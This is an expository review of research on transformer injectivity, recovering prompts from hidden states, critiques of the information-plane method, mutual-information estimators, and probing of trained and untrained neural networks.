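Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They computed the last-token states in several models, compared every pair, about 5 billion in all, and found no collisions at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
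|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Their threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, a thousandth of the smallest value in the table. The closest pairs they looked at were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only in a few blank lines at the end.

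The distances may grow from left to right mainly because the hidden states get longer, rather than because the network gets better at telling prompts apart. Von Strauss found that similar distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models grow mainly for this reason. After he divided by a typical length for each layer, the distances stayed roughly constant with depth. They also showed no steady trend while he trained a small GPT-2 from scratch.

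In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions, and report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give only about 13 billion pairs across all ten prompts.

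Even these searches cover almost none of the possible prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. They can show that nothing has gone obviously wrong in real models, but the case for injectivity depends on the proof.

The most interesting test for the question of representation used prompts that all have the same continuation. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, yet the states at "lazy" were all different. In the last layer of Mistral-7B, the smallest distance between any two was 3.494. If each passage is equally likely, the state carries log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits about which passage preceded the instruction, and none of those bits affect the answer.

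### What rounding does

Rounding could still merge states that are very close together. If m is the smallest distance between any two states, moving each state by less than m/2 cannot make any two of them equal. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to a grid with spacing δ moves the state by at most √d·δ/2, so von Strauss concludes that there can be no collisions as long as:

δ < m/√d

A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so √d is 64. With the distances in the table, the spacing would have to be below about 0.01 in the last layer and 0.000016 in the first. These limits allow for the worst possible rounding errors, so coarser rounding may do no harm.

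Von Strauss then rounded the hidden states of real models on up to 100,000 texts. He found no collisions with 8 bits per value and a modest number with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the states. A model with rounded weights is a slightly different network that still computes its states in higher precision, so there is less reason to expect its states to merge. They also report that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between states. Their figures show this for the 8-bit models, but at 4 bits the increase was only 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 54% for Mistral-7B. The baseline is also uncertain, because they give the smallest distance in Llama's last layer as 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another. Both values are hundreds of thousands of times larger than the threshold, so the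 conclusion about collisions is safe, but the exact distances are not very reliable.

### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Every prompt has its own state, but recovering the prompt from that state requires an algorithm. Nikolaou and colleagues designed one, called SIPIT, which uses the fact that the state at each token depends only on that token and the earlier ones.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". Someone has a copy of the model and the prompt's hidden states at both positions in some layer. They run the model on "a", "b" and "c" and find that only "a" gives the first state. Then they run "a a", "a b" and "a c" and find that "a b" gives the second. This takes at most six runs, while trying every two-token prompt takes up to nine. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this method takes at most about a million runs, while trying every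 prompt takes up to about 10⁹⁴.

SIPIT rarely needs to try the whole vocabulary. It starts with an artificial embedding and uses gradients to adjust it so that the model's state moves closer to the observed one. It then tries the real tokens nearest to that embedding first. In GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in about 28 seconds on average. Ninety of the prompts were ordinary sentences and ten were random tokens. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything, but took about 3,890 seconds. An earlier gradient method, HardPrompts, recovered nothing, although Nikolaou and colleagues had to adapt it from models that handle images. SIPIT also made no mistakes on 50 prompts of 10 tokens in each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token, or roughly 60 tokens in Mistral and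 270 in Llama.

These results are impressive, but they test much less than the theorem proves. SIPIT needs the model and the states at every position. By the time it reaches the twentieth token, it has already recovered the first nineteen, so it only needs the twentieth state to distinguish between candidates for the twentieth token. According to the theorem, the twentieth state alone identifies all twenty. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from that one state is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method for future work.

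Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search with the same access to GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until the model's state matched the observed one, then looked for a real token nearby. This recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. When they ran both methods on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them in 0.65 seconds per token, while their method recovered 73% in 17.8 seconds per token or 96% in 30.6, depending on the settings.

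Most of their errors were on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens are crowded together, so a small error in the artificial embedding leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. But the states contained "the" just as surely as the names, so a decoder's errors are not a list of what a state leaves out.

### Recovering the prompt from the last state alone

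Two groups have trained decoders to do what SIPIT cannot. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to feed a single last-token state into another language model, which wrote out the text. For 16-token passages, the overlap with the original words scored between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match. The decoder recovered the general topic better than the wording. For example, when the original was the opening of a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards, it wrote about the 80th. The overlap fell as texts got longer, from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64 in Llama-3.1-8B.

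Zhao and colleagues also found that the middle layers were easiest to decode, with the best scores at around layers 10 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the theorem holds at each layer, as von Strauss argues, the last-token state at layer 5 identifies the text just as well as the one at layer 10. The peak must then come from how easily this particular decoder can read each layer.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, separates three meanings of "invertible". In the strict sense, every output must come from exactly one input. Transformers fail this because components such as normalisation map many different lists of numbers to the same one. In a weaker sense, a model is invertible on a finite set of texts if each text gives a different state, and Badger takes this to be almost guaranteed. In the practical sense, someone must be able to find the inverse with a reasonable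 amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

In practice, decoders recover the input of language models poorly. Badger trained decoders on the last-token states of three pretrained models and measured the share of tokens they put in the right place. This share was 35% to 40% for texts of 16 tokens, but only 5% to 6% for texts of 512 tokens. For BERT, the share for 16-token texts rose from 40% to 72% on mathematical web pages, which are less varied.

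Badger concludes that the states contain relatively little information about the input. This doesn't follow if "contain" refers to mutual information, because a decoder's score only gives a lower bound on it. He measured how much a decoder of a certain size can learn to read in a certain time. That can be more useful than mutual information to someone who wants to use the state in place of the text, or who is worried about privacy. But Nikolaou and colleagues are right to warn that a company that stores the states at every position is in effect storing its users' text, since SIPIT needs only those states and the model to recover it.

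### What injectivity means for probing

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their injectivity theorem gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation, because the information is still in the state when a probe fails to find it. Pimentel and colleagues used injectivity to argue that looking for information in a state is pointless, because we know in advance that it is there.

Nikolaou and colleagues claim that when a method fails to recover information from a hidden state, the information is still there. Experiments on recovery support this. Słowikowski and Majewski's search failed on 27 of 100 prompts at its standard settings, and SIPIT recovered every one of them from states of the same model. But the claim needs a restriction, because the theorem only guarantees that the state contains the information in the text so far. A probe for a user's age, for example, may fail because the message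 doesn't reveal it.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument also has exceptions. When states are rounded to 4 bits, some texts end up with the same state, so information about the input is lost, though usually very little. If 100,000 texts are equally likely, a state that identifies the text carries 16.6 bits, and each pair of texts that share a state reduces this by 0.00002 bits on average. A thousand such pairs would reduce it by only 0.02 bits.

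The larger problem for Nikolaou and colleagues is that injectivity takes away the usual reason for being interested in a probe's success. The second step of the proof shows that a transformer is injective before it has learned anything, so the presence of information in its states can't be a sign of learning. Nor is it a sign of use, since the state identifies the passages before "lazy" even though the model has no use for them there. At most, injectivity gives probing a foundation for explaining failures. It doesn't clearly help causal analysis either, since it also lets a sufficiently flexible alignment map (a function that translates layer states into the variables of a proposed algorithm) find algorithms that a network may not use.

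Pimentel and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question of whether the presence of information tells us what a state represents. They argue that it doesn't, and they recommended studying ease of extraction instead, which is what the trained decoders measure in practice. In Badger's comparison of three transformers on texts of 512 tokens, for example, the decoders recovered 4.67% of the tokens from an untrained network, 5.01% from one trained to predict the next token, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input. If all three networks are injective, their states carry the same amount of information about the text.

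## What estimators of information measure when the true value is fixed

Badger's scores measured how easily a decoder can read a state, so they could differ between networks with the same amount of information. Other researchers have tried to estimate mutual information itself, in networks where we can work out the true value in advance. Their estimates rise and fall during training and differ between layers while the true value stays the same, so something else must cause the variation.

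### The information plane

The information bottleneck theory predicts a loss of irrelevant information. To look for it, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted layers on the information plane. The horizontal axis is I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, and the vertical axis is I(T;Y), its information about the label that the network learns to predict. Each layer traces a path as training goes on.

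Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units with the tanh activation, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The input was 12 bits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, and the label was a single bit. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. Then they counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

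The paths had two phases, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called fitting and compression. During fitting, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. During compression, which lasted thousands more, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit, that is, learn quirks of their training examples that make them worse on new ones. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples.

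But for almost all weights, every layer of this network carries all 12 bits about the input and all the input's information about the label, which is 0.99 bits because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the labels slightly random. So the true values cannot have gone through either phase. The binned estimate for the last layer could not have reached 12 bits, because the layer's two units allow only 30 × 30 = 900 combinations of bins, which can carry at most 9.8 bits.

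Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of this difficulty. They pointed out that mutual information does not depend on how complicated a deterministic function is, and suggested adding a little noise to fix this, for example by treating a unit's output as a probability. But the hidden layers they measured had no noise, so their estimates could change only because of the binning.

### Binning the two-input network

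The network t = x1 + 0.5·x2 shows how this happens. Its state carries 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about XOR. Suppose we sort the states into bins of width 1, with borders at the whole numbers. The states 0 and 0.5 fall into one bin, and 1 and 1.5 fall into the next, so the bin determines x1 but gives no information about x2. The binned state therefore carries 1 bit about the input and 0 bits about XOR.

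If we double both weights, the states become 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each has its own bin, so the binned state carries 2 bits about the input and the full bit about XOR. If the next layer halves its weights, the network gives the same output as before for every input. Yet this layer would seem to have learned XOR on an information plane.

We can get the same result without changing the weights by moving the borders of the bins to −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on. The original states 0.5 and 1 then share a bin, while 0 and 1.5 each have their own. XOR is 1 for both states in the shared bin and 0 for the other two, so the binned state carries a full bit about XOR.

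Binned estimates can also break the data processing inequality. If one layer has the state t and the next layer doubles it, the binned information about XOR rises from 0 to 1 bit, which true mutual information cannot do. Geiger makes the same point in general terms. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) mentions a case in practice, an analysis of the image classifier VGG16 whose estimates violated the inequality at one layer.

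### Why compression depends on the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose steadily in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a different estimator that treats each state as if Gaussian noise had been added to it.

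They explained the contrast with a single unit. It multiplies an input x, drawn from a normal distribution, by a weight w and applies tanh, and an observer sorts the output into 30 bins. When w is small, the activations stay near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread out and the binned information rises. But when w is very large, tanh pushes nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, into the first or last bin, and the binned information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit is flat on only one side. It outputs zero for half of its inputs, but its outputs for the other half spread over more bins as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

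Because the weights start small and grow during training, the binned estimate for a tanh layer rises and then falls. Binning a tanh network in this way should therefore show a compression phase, whether or not compression helps the network learn.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness because it uses all the training examples at every step, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. They also found no consistent link between compression and good performance on new data. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed, and some networks that did not compress performed well.

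One result from Saxe and colleagues does fit the original idea. They trained a network without activation functions on a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs. The estimated information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, although the total information about the input did not fall. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate later phase. To get finite values, they had to assume noise that the network did not contain, so the fall means that the layer's response to the irrelevant inputs weakened relative to that assumed noise.

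### What the bins were detecting

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned estimates measure clustering. The estimate is high when a layer's states are spread over many bins, and it falls if training draws the states of similar inputs together into shared bins. The bin width determines how close two states must be to count as the same. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves for the original network with smaller and smaller bins, the curves settled at 12 bits.

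Geiger gives an example with 512 inputs in four equally common classes, where a layer maps each class to its own cluster. The layer's true information about the input is 9 bits. If each cluster falls in its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits, the entropy of the class. If all the clusters fall in a single bin, the estimate is zero. If the bins are small enough to separate every state, the estimate is 9 bits. Enlarging the bins has the same effect as shrinking all the states by the same factor, so a change in the estimate may mean only that the scale of the states has changed.

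Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed the clustering in an MNIST classifier by measuring the distances between states, without estimating any information. After one epoch of training, the distances between images of the same digit were already separate from the distances between images of different digits in the third and fourth layers. Such clusters make classification easier because a later layer can put a boundary between them. So the paths on the information plane did reflect an effect of training, but the effect is on the distances between states, and Shannon information does not depend on those distances.

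However, binning is a crude way to detect clusters in a wide layer. When Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit of the MNIST classifier only two bins, the estimate was still about 13.3 bits in every layer at every epoch. That is log₂ of 10,000, the number of images, so nearly every image had its own combination of bins. They could see the compression only by examining each unit separately.

The inconsistency in the literature is therefore unsurprising. Of the twenty studies in Geiger's review, five reported no compression and nine reported mixed results. Geiger judged the evidence that compression causes good performance on new data to be weaker than the evidence that it does not.

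### Adding noise

To make mutual information depend on the weights, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use. If two states are close together relative to the noise, a later layer cannot reliably distinguish them. The resulting mutual information always obeys the data processing inequality, which the binned estimates can violate.

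We can see the effect in the two-input network by adding to t a random number drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A noisy value of 0.3, for example, could have come from the state 0 or the state 0.5, which have different XORs. Three quarters of the time, the noisy value leaves two equally likely inputs, so on average 0.75 of the 2 bits about the input are missing. In half of all cases, those two inputs differ in XOR, so on average half a bit about XOR is missing.

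| How we observe the state | Input, original weights | XOR, original weights | Input, doubled weights | XOR, doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Bins with borders at whole numbers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Bins with borders halfway between | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Noise between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 bits | 0.5 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

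The last row describes the network if the network itself adds the noise, and the observer if the observer adds it. When the network adds the noise, the next layer receives a noisy state and cannot remove the noise. Doubling the weights then lets the next layer recover XOR every time instead of guessing half the time. When an observer adds the noise only to calculate a number, the next layer receives the exact state and the noise doesn't affect the network. Saxe and colleagues call this kind of noise "somewhat arbitrary". They describe a family of networks that all compute the same function but have different mutual information with the input once an observer adds noise.

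In their experiments, Goldfeld and colleagues put noise in the network itself, so their estimates measure a real property of those networks. It is harder to say what the estimates imply about an ordinary network, which has no noise. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call the noisy network an "auxiliary framework", and the argument for using it is that it behaves much like the ordinary one. An MNIST classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At low noise levels, the internal states were also similar to those of the network without noise.

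This evidence rules out high noise levels, but it does not single out one level. In the MNIST classifier, any level up to about 0.1 is equally harmless. Yet the level can determine whether compression appears at all. In the 12–10–7–5–4–3–2 tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues saw clear compression with noise of 0.005 and only very mild compression with 0.01. The states formed clusters in both cases, but with the larger noise, the states within a cluster were already hard to tell apart before the cluster tightened, so tightening it lost little more information. They also say that they sometimes used more noise than was best for the network, because their estimator needs more samples when the noise is small. A level chosen for that reason depends on how much computation the observer can do.

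Ordinary networks have some imprecision, such as rounding, but it doesn't supply the missing noise level. Computers usually store numbers to a fixed count of significant digits, so the gaps between storable numbers are wider for larger numbers. Doubling every state also doubles the gaps, so the rounded states stay exactly as distinguishable as before. Fixed bins and fixed noise behave differently, as the table shows. Judging by von Strauss's tests on language models, rounding to 8 bits or more also merges so few states that the information would barely change from its constant value.

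The other source is dropout, which is normally active only during training. It helps the network (the MNIST classifier made only 39 errors with it), but it removes very little information from a tanh layer with discrete inputs. This is because, for almost all weights, each unit that stays on still gives every input a different value. With ten units and a 20% chance of switching each one off, the input is lost only if all ten are off, which happens about once in ten million times.

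Results from the noisy networks also cast doubt on the link between compression and learning. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that fewer units reached the flat ends of tanh, the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new inputs was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network. In the unconstrained network, error on new inputs began to grow after about 3,200 epochs, while two layers were still compressing.

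### Networks with discrete activations

The observer does not have to choose bins or noise when a network's units have only a few possible outputs. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Such layers can merge inputs, so the true mutual information can change during training. Doubling a unit's weights and offset does not change its outputs, so the mutual information does not depend on their scale.

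They still had to estimate the information from a limited number of examples. The usual method is to count how often each pattern of 0s and 1s occurs. This fails when there are more possible patterns than examples, because every example has its own pattern and the estimate is log₂ N for N examples. In their simulation with 1,000 samples, estimates for fair coins were accurate up to about seven coins and then levelled off at about 10 bits, although 20 coins have 20 bits of entropy. They calculated that about 800 examples are enough for a layer of seven units and 10,000 for a layer of ten, but many earlier studies had used wider layers.

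Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 networks on four data sets and analysed only the layers that were narrow enough. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input fell by at least a quarter from its highest value. In one network for MNIST, this information ended slightly above 3.32 bits, or log₂ 10, which suggests that the layer had reduced all the images to about ten patterns, one for each digit. These losses of information are real, but networks that compressed more did not consistently do better on new data. The relationship depended on the task, the architecture and how strongly the training kept the weights small.

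The information in these binary networks was highest at the first epoch, while in binned tanh networks it rises at first. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this is because small random weights produce random patterns of 0s and 1s in a binary network, but in a tanh network they produce activations near zero, which fill only a few bins. If they are right, the early rise in the binned estimates is also an effect of the binning.

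Researchers still use the information plane for networks with continuous activations. *Understanding the role of autoencoders for stiff dynamical systems using information theory* (2025) reports a short fitting phase and a longer compression phase, and attributes the fine-tuning of the network's predictions to compression. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) uses the plane to compare models that analyse tissue samples, and treats lower information about the input as evidence of a better summary. If the models are deterministic, measured differences in this information come from the estimator and the spacing of the states. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that finite values on the plane generally require an extra choice, such as bins, noise or a kernel.

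Another response is to openly measure something other than mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a layer's input a linear decoder can recover from its output, in nine image classifiers, and they describe the result as relative to the decoder. In most of the classifiers, the recoverable share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Four layers of identical shape in one network had shares of 52%, 85%, 52% and 38%. The share depended largely on how many directions the input varied in compared with the number of outputs. This is useful to know about a layer and requires no claim about its total information.

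### Encoders that cannot lose information

In the information-plane dispute, a theorem showed that the true mutual information was constant for almost all weights. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, built networks in which it was constant by construction.

Tschannen and colleagues wanted to know why a popular way of training on unlabelled images worked so well. The method uses two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, or code. Each encoder gets a different view of the same image, and the two are trained to increase an estimate of the mutual information between their codes. Tschannen and colleagues used the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits as the views. To judge the result, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the code of the top half alone. The same kind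 of classifier got about 85% right from the raw pixels of the top half.

One of their estimators, InfoNCE, uses a function called the critic to score the code of one top half against the codes of 128 bottom halves. The estimate is high if the critic scores the true pair much higher than the others, but it can never exceed log₂ 128, or 7 bits. The critic and the encoders train together.

In the key experiment, both encoders used RealNVP, an architecture that is invertible whatever its weights are. Each of its 30 stages leaves some of the numbers unchanged and shifts the others by an amount computed from the unchanged ones. Anyone who has the output can therefore compute the same shift and subtract it. Because the encoders lose no information, the mutual information between the two codes always equals the mutual information between the two halves of the image. An exact estimator would give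 the same value for all weights and provide no training signal.

The estimate nevertheless rose during training, and the classifier's accuracy rose with it, above the 85% it reached on pixels. The mutual information can't explain the improvement, because it was already at its maximum before training began. The improvement came from narrowing the gap between the estimate and the true value. This gap narrows as the codes become easier for the critic to match, and such codes were also easier for a linear classifier to read.

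Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder with the same invertible architecture to make the linear classifier fail. At first the encoder's output was almost identical to the raw pixels, and the classifier's accuracy matched the baseline. Accuracy fell below the baseline as training went on, even though the encoder kept all the information in the image. They note that a lossless image format such as PNG would probably have a similar effect, since a PNG file contains the whole picture but a linear classifier would struggle with its compressed bits.

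Another experiment used an architecture that could lose information but did not have to. The encoders initially copied the input exactly, so the mutual information was already as high as possible. As the estimate rose, the encoders became harder to invert, so training was pushing them towards losing information, yet the classifier's accuracy still went up.

More flexible critics raised the lower bound on the mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues say a better probe does. But the codes learned with these critics were worse for the linear classifier than those learned with simple critics. So estimating mutual information more closely can conflict with learning a more useful representation. These experiments used small images and one measure of usefulness, and different codes might work better for other tasks. But the argument that mutual information cannot explain the rise in accuracy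 holds for any data, because it depends only on the encoders being invertible.

### Eleven languages, and gains below zero

Probes raise the same problem in language models. Pimentel and colleagues compare a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, and define the gain as the information BERT's states carry about a label minus the information fastText's vectors carry about it. The true gain cannot be negative if each BERT state identifies its word.

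For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. The estimated gains for part of speech ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish to 0.27 bits in Korean, and were positive in only five of the eleven languages. The table shows, for five of the languages, how many bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained when the probe received different descriptions of the word. A one-hot vector is an arbitrary label for the word, such as its position in a list.

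| Language | Training words | Uncertainty before probing | After one-hot | After fastText | After BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Each probe's cross-entropy includes the probe's own error, so subtracting one cross-entropy from another gives:

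estimated gain = true gain + (error of the fastText probe) − (error of the BERT probe)

The estimate is negative whenever the BERT probe's extra error is larger than the true gain. In Turkish, the true uncertainty after BERT can be no more than the 0.23 bits that remained after fastText. The BERT probe left 0.36 bits, so at least 0.13 bits must be its own error, apart from chance variation in the test sentences. A shortage of training data may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Marathi had a gain of 0.14 bits with fewer than 3,000 training words, while Finnish had a gain of −0.06 bits with more than 160,000.

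The positive gains are no more reliable as measurements of the true gain, because the same two errors affect them.

Pimentel and colleagues also tried a task that depends more on context, predicting the grammatical relation between two words, such as whether a noun is the subject or object of a verb. The estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages, from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. They describe the English result as 12% more information than fastText gives, but the percentages are shares of the label's total entropy. In English, the fastText probe accounted for 3.48 of the 4.48 bits and the BERT probe for another 0.55, so BERT gave about 16% more than fastText.

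The comparison between one-hot and fastText vectors is stronger evidence because it does not involve BERT. If a one-hot vector identifies the word, nothing computed from the word alone can carry more information about its part of speech. Yet the fastText probe did better in all eleven languages, and in Tamil it left 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.57 for the one-hot probe. A probe given one-hot vectors has to learn each word's part of speech separately from labelled examples, so it learns nothing about words missing from those examples. fastText builds its vectors partly from the letters in a word and learns them from large amounts of unlabelled text, so words with similar endings or uses get similar vectors, and the probe can apply what it learned about one word to others.

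## Probes and feature-finding methods on untrained networks

A probe learns quickly from fastText vectors because similar words have similar vectors. Probes often do nearly as well on the states of a network with random weights as on those of a trained network, even though the random network has learned nothing about words.

Injectivity can't explain this by itself. It guarantees that the information is in the state, but not that a simple probe can find it or apply what it learned to new inputs. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) gave each sentence a vector of random numbers unrelated to its words. Such a vector identifies its sentence, so within the data set it carries all the information about any label. But when they trained probes on these vectors for ten tasks, such as predicting a sentence's length or the tense of its main verb, the probes had AUC scores between 0.498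 and 0.501 on new sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe scored 0.95 for sentence length when they used the average of the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words instead (GloVe, like fastText, gives each word one fixed vector).

A random network does better than random vectors because it treats similar inputs similarly.

### Why an untrained layer is easy to read

Suppose a layer of k units multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights with mean zero and variance 1/k. If two inputs differ by a vector v, the layer turns v into k random numbers, each with variance |v|²/k. The squared distance between the two resulting states is therefore |v|² on average, the same as between the inputs. If the weights are normally distributed, the squared distance typically differs from this average by a fraction √(2/k), or about 2% for a layer of 4,096 units. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss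 lemma is the general form of this result. Because inputs that were close together stay close together, a probe that has learned from one picture of a seven can recognise another that resembles it. A ReLU changes the distances, but in a wide random layer the new distance depends almost entirely on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so similar inputs still get similar states.

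If a random layer has no activation function and is at least as wide as its input, then for almost all weights, any linear probe on the input has an exact equivalent on the layer's output.

Probes on untrained language models can also use information from the token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. Some "untrained" networks keep the embeddings from a trained model and randomise only the layers above, so their input vectors already group similar words. Even if the embeddings are random, each occurrence of a token gets the same one, and a probe can learn which label goes with it. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the state it received, so the token's embedding passes up through the network even when the layers do nothing useful.

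A probe can often do well using only the token, without the rest of the sentence. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, knowing the word reduced the uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 bits to at most 0.64.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

A random layer can also make a label easier for a linear probe to read than it was in the input. For example, no straight line in the (x1, x2) plane separates the two inputs whose XOR is 1 from the two whose XOR is 0. A ReLU unit u = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for the others, so x1 + x2 − 2u equals XOR for all four inputs. A linear probe that sees x1, x2 and u therefore gets every case right. This unit has convenient weights, but a layer with many random ReLU units will almost always contain some that also let a linear probe compute XOR.

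In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear probe can fit. Suppose there are N points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one flat slice of the space (in a plane, no three on a line). The number of ways of assigning two labels that a linear probe can separate perfectly is:

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

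where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things out of n. For the four inputs in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

If N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ᴺ, which is every labelling. A BERT state has 768 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labels on 769 states in general position, including labels chosen by coin flip. This is because the probe has 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and one added constant), and each labelled state adds one equation they must satisfy. With 1,538 such states, the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings, and with 2,000 it can fit fewer than one in a billion billion.

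A probe's accuracy on its training examples may reveal nothing about the state. This is a practical problem for large layers, such as the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3, which have a few million numbers each. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) shrank such layers before probing them, partly because a probe that can fit random labels would make the measurements meaningless.

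A probe trained on random labels learns nothing that helps it predict the labels of new inputs, so accuracy on new inputs is informative. However, probes on untrained networks often do well on new inputs too.

### The early experiments

Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes as a general tool for studying networks. They found that a linear probe did better on deeper layers, even though the data processing inequality rules out any gain in information. They compared this to the difference between a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code. A person could recognise the lion in time to escape from the photograph, but not from the printout.

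They also probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. The probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with most of the improvement at the first ReLU. The random layers spread the images out, making the digits easier to separate, as the extra unit did for XOR.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) extended the question to language in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update their state after each word. Some had been trained to predict the next word, to translate, or to reproduce their input, and one kept its random starting weights, including random word embeddings. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and learned to predict each word's part of speech (45 labels) and its CCG supertag (1,327 labels), which describes how the word can combine with its neighbours.

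When Zhang and Bowman trained probes on all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points behind on supertagging. With 1% of the data, the best trained network lost 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and 9 on supertagging, and the untrained network fell below every trained one and below a baseline that gives each word its most common label.

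They suspected that with plenty of data, the probe was working out the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorising which label went with which combination. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single state. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any of the trained ones. A trained LSTM may lose some of this information or only make it harder to read, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, an untrained network is good for recovering the words of the sentence, though a trained one is better for learning about grammar from a few examples.

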